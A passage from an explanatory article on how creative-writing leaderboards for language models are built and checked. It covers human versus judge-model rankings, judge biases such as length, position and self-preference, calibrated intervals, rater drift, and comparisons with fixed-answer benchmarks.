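| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 8 |

The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.12. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the positions of the Google model and the two OpenAI models. Both leaderboards put the other five models in almost the same order.

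The settings might explain some of this. Mazur ran the OpenAI models at chosen levels of reasoning effort, while Surge AI used the defaults. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 53 of Mazur's 400 prompts, and its rating excludes the refusals. The difference in prompts is less likely to explain GPT-5.2's low rank on Hemingway-bench. Surge AI's writers thought the model was excellent at emails and marketing copy but weaker at creative tasks, so the business prompts probably helped it.

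EQ-Bench's order also differs. It put Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 192 points, while the two are level at 1038 on Hemingway-bench. The usual Elo formula can't convert the 192-point gap into a win rate, because EQ-Bench fixes two models on its scale, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and Ministral 3B at 200. Fixing the second model also sets the size of a point.

### A story that won on seven criteria out of nine

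Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but the difference could be due to chance if there were fewer than about 200 comparisons. "As little as" also suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results.

Surge AI's main example is a request for a short story about leaving high school for college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2, then second on EQ-Bench, wrote a story with four metaphors in its first five sentences. Several of Surge AI's writers unanimously preferred the story by Gemini 3 Flash. One complained that Kimi K2's metaphors made little sense and that its story ended years after college.

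EQ-Bench's judge chose Kimi K2's story. It marks the winner on each of nine criteria with one to five plus signs, and it gave Kimi K2 28 plus signs across seven criteria, including coherence and originality. Gemini 3 Flash got three plus signs across the other two, for avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". The judge therefore detected the ornate prose that annoyed the human readers, but it rewarded the same prose on the other seven criteria, which outweighed these two.

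One story proves little, and Surge AI chose it to make a point. The company has a commercial reason to show that automatic judges fail. According to its own announcements, it has also worked for Anthropic, whose model leads its leaderboard. But human and model judges also disagree about Kimi K2's overall results. Professional writers rank it 33rd of 35 models on Hemingway-bench, while the judge models on Mazur's old 0–10 leaderboard put a later version of it fifth, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Judge models from different companies all seem to give its style high scores, so a panel of them would not necessarily correct the mistake.

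### Testing judges against Reddit votes

*LitBench* is a larger test, and judge models do better on it. Fein and colleagues took human-written stories from a Reddit forum where people answer writing prompts and readers upvote the stories they like. They made 43,827 pairs for training judges and 2,480 for testing them. The judge has to pick the story in each pair that got more upvotes.

| Judge | Correct choices |
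|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ready-made | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, ready-made | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ready-made | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ready-made | 73% |
| Best judges trained on *LitBench* | 78% |

One of the two best-performing trained judges was a version of Llama with only 8 billion parameters. It gives each story a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two stories' scores predicts the winner, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy fell to 72% when a judge was trained to write out its reasoning before choosing. Reasoning helps with maths, but here it may have led judges to favour qualities that are easy to explain.

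Reddit votes measure popularity on one forum, which overlaps with quality but isn't the same. A reader who upvotes one story in a pair may not have read the other. Fein and colleagues reduced the obvious distortions by using only stories with at least ten upvotes and pairs in which the winner led by at least a quarter of its own total. The winner also had to be the newer story, so extra time on the site couldn't explain its lead. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the result.

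They acknowledge that humour, timing and an author's reputation still affect upvotes. In the 50 pairs they read, the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. A judge trained on these votes may therefore underrate a quiet story with neither.

The trained judge was 78% accurate on Reddit stories but did much worse on other writing. For each of 40 prompts, it picked the best and worst of 64 stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Crowd workers agreed with its choice only 56.4% of the time, although a best story should be easy to tell from a worst one. Crowd workers often disagree about stories, which limits how well any judge could do. But on five other sets of writing comparisons, most of them with text by language models, the judge's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and on four of them it was close to chance. Fein and colleagues say the crowd workers' votes confirm that the judge works on new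 stories, but the support is weak. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the judge's accuracy on Reddit stories carries over to stories by language models.

### Biases that a leaderboard can and can't correct

Position bias is the easiest to correct, because balancing the order of the two answers removes most of it, as it does with human raters. *Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2025) analysed more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judge models and found that position bias was too consistent to be chance. The bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers, so it matters most for closely matched models, which are also the hardest to rank.

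Length bias is harder to correct. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates a judge's preference into "desirability", such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which grows with length. Extra sentences often make a story worse, even though extra information can improve a factual answer. EQ-Bench cuts each output to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, before comparing. This stops a model from winning by writing more, but the judge never reads the end of a longer story.

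EQ-Bench's documentation lists biases that the benchmark doesn't control for. Its Claude judge may give higher scores to stories by Claude models, and it marks erotica down severely. It may also reward other qualities that readers don't value, including phrases that language models overuse. The documentation recommends reading the sample stories, because the scores can't replace a reader's own judgment.

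How much judges favour their own writing is uncertain. In 2024, EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* tested judge models on stories by 19 models and reported each judge's bias towards itself and towards models from the same company. But a judge can also choose its own output simply because it judges badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) allowed for this and found that only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference were still statistically significant. Claude models' high rankings on EQ-Bench are therefore weak evidence of favouritism, especially since a Claude model also leads Hemingway-bench.

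A leaderboard's error bars usually don't account for differences between judges. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas) gives an example from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Gemini 2.5 ranked second with a 79% win rate under one judge and eighth with 49% under another, though the published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

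A judge model can disagree with human raters about many pairs and still rank the models correctly, provided its mistakes don't favour one model. In the running example, the raters preferred A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons. Suppose two judges compare the same 100 pairs, and each disagrees with the raters on 27 of them. The first judge makes mistakes at random, so it should pick A about 55 times and still rank A first. The second favours ornate prose, which B writes, and all its mistakes favour B, so it picks A only 33 times and ranks B first.

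| Votes from | Agreement with raters | A's wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 60 | 70 |
| Judge with random mistakes | 73% | 55 | 35 |
| Judge that loves ornate prose | 73% | 33 | −123 |

Both judges are as accurate as the best off-the-shelf judge on *LitBench*, but only one ranks A first. More comparisons would make that judge's ranking more reliable, but for the other judge they would only reduce the uncertainty around a wrong ranking. Evaluators therefore need to know both how often a judge is wrong and which models its mistakes favor.

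On general chat, the mistakes that language models make in judging single comparisons mostly cancel out in the overall ranking. Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models compare answers from 55 models on Chatbot Arena prompts. The judges matched the human vote only 44% to 48% of the time when ties counted as a third option, and 72% to 78% of the time when both the judge and the person picked a winner. Yet the judges' rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking.

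A benchmark can also correlate highly with human ratings but fail to separate close models. In LMSYS's 2024 comparison of 20 models, MT-bench had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena, but its 95% intervals separated only 23% of model pairs, compared with 86% for the Arena.

### Putting an interval around the judge's error

Kargi and Salinas found that judges ranked the models in nearly the right order but scored strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 46 Elo points.

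This happens because a standard fit counts every win equally. Suppose a judge scores A's answer 8.2 out of 10 and B's 8.0 on most prompts. People would barely notice the difference and might choose A 55% of the time, but the judge records a win for A on nearly every prompt.

Their remedy is to count a narrow win as only part of a win. If s is the difference between the two scores, A's share of the win is:

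1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

This β, which is unrelated to TrueSkill's, sets how quickly a win approaches full credit as the difference in scores grows. The program estimates it from human votes on other models. For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a 9-to-8 win counts as 0.65 of a win and an 8-to-2 win counts as 0.97. Across the eight judges, the average error fell from 46 points to 18, and the order of the models hardly changed.

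The second step, *conformal prediction*, uses the judge's past errors to put an interval around a new model's rating. It starts with models that have both human and judge ratings, and calculates for each one:

error = |judge rating − human rating| / standard error of the judge rating

Kargi and Salinas used 27 such models at a time. For a 90% interval, the method takes the 26th smallest of the 27 errors, q, and gives the new model this range:

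judge rating ± q × standard error

If q is 4 and the judge rates a new model at 1550 with a standard error of 10, the interval for the model's human rating is 1510 to 1590. An ordinary 95% interval would be only 1530 to 1570, because it accounts for chance variation in the choice of prompts but not for differences between the judge's ratings and human ratings.

With partial wins, the typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. Even 74 points (about ±37) is too wide to separate most leading writers, since those ranked second to 17th on Hemingway-bench span only 60 points.

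The 90% guarantee holds only if the new model resembles a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. A developer who trains a model to please the judge breaks this condition, and Kimi K2's ornate stories show how a model could break it even without such training. The guarantee is also an average over all models, so the intervals could fail much more often for one company's models. The test used general chat, so a writing leaderboard would need to measure the errors again on stories. Hemingway-bench already has human ratings for 35 models, enough to try this if a judge model compared their outputs on the same prompts.

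### How many human votes can a judge save?

An evaluator can also use a judge to supplement a small number of human votes. Kargi and Salinas cite several such methods. In the simplest version, the judge votes on thousands of pairs and people vote on a random few hundred of them. The evaluator then corrects the judge's overall win rate by the average difference between the human and judge votes on the shared pairs. This removes the bias for ornate prose in the example above, because the difference measures how far that bias moved the result.

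The saving depends on how closely the judge's votes match the raters'. If r is the correlation between their votes, n human votes are worth at most n / (1 − r²), even with unlimited judge votes and the best weighting of the correction. For the two judges in the example, r is 0.45 and 0.57, so 200 human votes would be worth about 250 and 300. If random mistakes affected only 10% of pairs, they would be worth about 540.

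## Where are these rankings less reliable than fixed-answer benchmarks?

A pairwise rating depends on the model's opponents and on who votes, so it is a poor guide to whether a model writes well in absolute terms or has improved since last year. Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't depend on opponents or voters. Pairwise rankings usually match accuracy closely on questions with known answers, but stories have none, so evaluators can only check a ranking of models' stories indirectly.

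| | Pairwise rating | Fixed-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| What the score refers to | How often raters prefer the model to others in the pool | Share of the questions answered correctly |
| Zero point | Arbitrary | No correct answers |
| Comparable across years | Only with a fixed set of reference models or texts | Yes, if the questions and marking stay the same |
| Main sources of error | Few votes, divided tastes, length and style, changing opponents | Few or repetitive questions, mistakes in the key, sensitivity to wording |
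| Cost | Someone must read every pair | Questions are expensive to write, but marking is cheap |
| Leakage into training | Developers can train for raters' tastes | Models can memorise answers |
| Room at the top | No maximum, but raters may stop noticing differences | Nothing above 100% |

Leakage is a bigger problem for fixed-answer tests than for these rankings because models can memorise the answers. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks agents that operate computers, lists the usual defences: test-makers keep the questions out of plain-text files, replace them regularly or have people write new ones designed to make current models fail.

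### Why a rating can change when the model hasn't

On a scale with a fixed average, adding or removing a model shifts every rating, as the example of the weak model D showed, and it changes win shares too. If the evaluator in the running example replaces C with a model 100 points stronger than A, A's rating falls from 1572 to 1491 and its share of wins falls from 65% to 48%. Public leaderboards change often. Arena added models on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026, and two days later it began counting a new kind of vote in its image ranking.

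A different mix of prompts can also reverse the order of two models, as the example of poems and letters showed, and different raters can do the same. When *JudgeArena* (2026) replaced the human voters in 2,000 Arena comparisons with a judge model, the ratings of 20 models changed by an average of 54 points. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because each model had only about 100 comparisons.

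*SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites a more extreme result from Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of 115 arena voters. These personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.43 when Elo was used. A gap this large suggests that many voters cast too few votes for a stable personal ranking, so the 0.04 probably exaggerates how much their tastes differed.

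Raters' standards also rise over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes comparing fixed versions of models from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could choose either answer, a tie or "both are bad". For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Newcomers were harsher from their first vote, but the same voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who voted can't explain the whole rise.

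However, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change during 2024. This is good evidence for comparing texts instead of scoring them one at a time, because absolute scores for the same texts would probably have fallen.

Rising standards among voters can still affect ratings through ties. Chen and colleagues use a common method that counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and over some months the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, about the drop they found in 2024. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, although it still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

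Accuracy on a fixed-answer benchmark is steadier than these rankings. If an unchanged model answers the same questions under the same settings, its score varies only because of randomness in its answers. Even changing the prompting style moved scores by less than 1.6 points in *LLMEval-Fair* (2025).

### Fixed opponents

The best remedy for a changing pool is to compare every new model with the same opponents. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. A judge model compares each new model's translations of 70 texts with saved translations by the same 20 models, which takes 1,400 judgments and costs about $7 per model. The benchmark fits each new model's score separately, so models added later can't change it.

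This method limits how high a model can score again, though. The best reference model already scores 9.94 out of 10, so a much better translator could gain at most 0.06 points. Scores are also comparable only if the judge stays the same.

A story evaluator can use saved stories in the same way, by mixing some from last year into this year's comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that fixed references can also correct absolute verdicts. For 18 models that voters judged often, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. Subtracting the monthly changes seen on pairs involving other models reduced the rise to 0.19 points.

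### Do pairwise votes find the more accurate model?

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested pairwise rankings on five benchmarks with answer keys: MMLU-Pro (exam questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school maths), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write their own answers. A judge model without the key then compared two answers to the same question and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. For each benchmark, they fitted Bradley–Terry to 5,000 to 115,000 of these choices and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with their ranking by accuracy.

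With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge, the two rankings had correlations above 0.9 on four benchmarks, and only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The paper's summary gives a correlation above 0.9 for all five benchmarks, but a rank correlation can't exceed about 0.87 when 20% of the pairs among 11 models are in the wrong order.

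The choice of rating system made a small difference. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Bradley–Terry put about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, plain win share 11%, TrueSkill 12% and Elo 14%.

The effect of the five judge models' ability on the rankings is clearest on SimpleQA. The table compares pairwise choices with a simpler method, in which the judge marks each answer right or wrong. A random ranking would get 50% of pairs wrong.

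| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Wrongly ordered pairs, comparing | Wrongly ordered pairs, marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

A judge that could answer only one question in 20 still produced a useful ranking by comparing answers, but this didn't work for every weak judge. The ranking from phi-4 was little better than random, and gemma-3-27b-it produced a better ranking by marking answers correct or incorrect than by comparing them, though only by chance. It marked 91% of attempted answers correct, and the few it marked incorrect came mostly from the weakest models.

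### Style and the echo effect

Remeli and Hardt also adjusted the ratings for length, headers, bold text, lists and whether the answer came from the judge's own company, but this only slightly improved the match with accuracy. The small improvement is surprising because both answers were right, or both wrong, in almost 60% of comparisons, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. Even so, a ranking from these comparisons alone put only 16% of model pairs in the wrong order.

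Part of the explanation is *echo*, where a model doesn't stop after its final answer but repeats it or invents new questions and answers. A test of whether this influenced the judge, o3, used 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard in which neither answer had an echo. Three more copies of the question and answer were then added to one side. The judge originally chose answer A 65% of the time. It chose A 29% of the time when the echo was added to A, and 81% when it was added to B. When exactly one answer was correct, the echo made no clear difference.

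Echo helped the rankings because the less accurate models tended to echo more. A developer who fixed this fault would gain rating points without improving the model's answers. The small effect of style may therefore depend on this set of models, and the study didn't test models trained to win comparisons. It also left out models within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, which are the hardest to rank, but restoring them on GSM8K weakened the match only slightly.

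### Why right and wrong answers must give the same ranking

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, found an even closer match between Elo-scale ratings and accuracy, but without using votes. Their benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about faults in industrial equipment. A model beat another on a question if it was right and the other was wrong, and questions that both got right or both got wrong did not count. Ratings for 29 models, fitted to 633,252 wins and losses, correlated with accuracy at 0.993, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997.

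On a fixed-answer benchmark, ranking models by wins minus losses over all opponents gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Suppose model X answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, model Y answers 70, and both are right on 60. X wins the 20 comparisons where only it is right, and Y wins 10. The difference of 10 equals the difference in correct answers. This holds whatever the overlap, because questions that both get right add equally to both totals.

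Bradley–Terry differs slightly because it uses the ratio of wins to losses. With 20 wins and 10 losses, X leads by 120 points. If both models answered the same 69 questions correctly and their accuracies were unchanged, X would have 11 wins and 1 loss and lead by 417 points. Because the lead can change while the accuracies stay the same, the correlation is just below 1. The result shows that Bradley–Terry can summarise marks, but not that raters prefer better work.

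### Does this carry over to stories?

Remeli and Hardt leave open whether their result extends to tasks without a correct answer. There is good reason to doubt it, because the judge in their experiment ignored the echo when only one answer was correct. Stories are neither correct nor incorrect, so every comparison of two stories resembles the comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong. Superficial cues still produced a fairly good ranking in those comparisons, but only because they correlated with accuracy. Nobody has shown that length or ornate prose correlates as strongly with quality in fiction.

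*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judge models on creative writing after screening out texts with serious errors and pairs with large length differences. On 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, 14 general-purpose judge models agreed with trained annotators only 53.9% of the time on average. One specially trained judge matched 81.8% of the annotators' choices in English, so those choices weren't arbitrary. The general-purpose judges had apparently relied on cues that the screening removed.

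Judge models can give scores close to human ones and still rank texts differently. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models graded 55 essays. Showing them marked examples cut their average error from 13.4 points to 3.2, but their ranking of the essays still didn't match the human ranking. The human marks were also an unreliable guide to rank, which may explain part of the mismatch.

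These results concern judge models. People can usually identify the better answer when there is one, as the crowd workers did in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*. Stories have no fixed answer to check a ranking against, so an evaluator can only test whether the ranking has the properties a measure of quality should have.

### Checking a ranking without an answer key

One check is to recruit two groups of raters from different places and fit their votes separately. Random error lowers the correlation between the two rankings, but the evaluator can correct for this:

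underlying correlation = observed correlation / √(r₁ × r₂)

If two rankings each have a reliability of 0.8 and their observed correlation is 0.6, the underlying correlation is 0.75 (0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.8)). Agreement is more convincing when the two groups of raters have reasons to disagree, as MFA students and general readers do, because similar readers may share a bias, such as a preference for longer stories.

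Including texts with known faults tests whether raters notice them. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, checks its judge partly by having it choose between a true answer and one that people have labelled wrong. A story evaluator could have raters compare a story with a copy that has shuffled paragraphs, a missing ending or a last scene that contradicts the first. If the intact version wins 90% of the votes, at most 20% of the votes can be random clicks, since about half of random clicks would pick the damaged copy. The evaluator should test each kind of damage separately. If raters catch shuffled paragraphs 95% of the time but contradictory endings only 60%, the ranking is weak evidence about endings. These tests don't help with the harder question of which of two sound stories is better.

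Expert rankings are a more useful check on a leaderboard meant to measure craft than on one meant to measure popularity, because experts and other readers have different preferences. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) used a language model to score passages for novelty and for how well their expressions fitted the context. The novelty scores tended to align with the preferences of both experts and crowd workers, but the fit scores aligned only with those of crowd workers.

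Later behaviour is the most independent check, because nobody has to judge quality. Teachers' comparisons of pupils' writing predict how well the pupils will write later, according to No More Marking's *How reliably can we judge writing?*. The predictions are weaker for older pupils, whose more sophisticated writing produces less consensus. But the later scores are also judgments of writing, so a bias that affected both sets of judgments would make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

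An evaluator could give readers the first chapter of a fiction serial by a randomly chosen model and record how many ask for the second. If 60% of 200 readers continue with model A's serial and 50% of another 200 continue with model B's, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Readers can also continue a bad book because of a cliffhanger, so this test measures engagement more than literary merit. No story leaderboard described here has published such a test.

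### When pairwise rankings are weakest

Pairwise rankings are harder to trust when the texts are long, the models are similar and the prompts vary. Thwaites, Kollias and Paquot (2024), in *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment*, studied language learners' essays under almost these conditions because earlier research had focused on fairly short texts. Most evaluations of fiction by leading models involve all three conditions.

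Rankings become less reliable when the models are similar in quality, because the real differences shrink while the rating errors stay the same size. Suppose every rating has a standard error of 30 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, about 92% of the variance in the measured ratings is real. If the standard deviation is 30 points, that share falls to half. The same method can therefore rank last year's models well but fail to separate this year's best models if they are closer in quality.

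The rankings are even less reliable when the pool keeps changing without fixed references, when readers' tastes differ sharply, or when judge models vote and nobody has checked them against human raters. The rankings also only compare models with each other, so one model will come first even if all of them write badly.

### When fixed-answer scores mislead too

A fixed-answer benchmark has a maximum score, which limits how much improvement it can measure. De Silva and colleagues report a best score of 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, so future models can gain at most 5.9 points.

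A fixed-answer benchmark can also contain far fewer independent questions than it appears to. *DiagnosticIQ* built 5,180 of its questions from only 118 expert-written rules. Models tended to get most of a rule's questions right or most of them wrong, so the 5,180 questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. When *DiagnosticIQ* treated each rule as one observation, it found no clear difference between the top two models.

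A high score may also depend on the format. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 73.6%, but fell to 59.8% when each question had ten options instead of four. Rewording those ten-option questions barely changed its overall score, yet it answered both versions correctly only 48% of the time. In another test, the researchers reversed a condition in each question, for example changing "above 80 degrees" to "below", and added "none of the above" as the new correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 21% of the time and chose the old answer 63% of the time.

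Accuracy can be the wrong thing to measure. De Silva and colleagues added up the money that each model's correct answers would have saved, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, although Claude Opus 4.6 answered more questions correctly.
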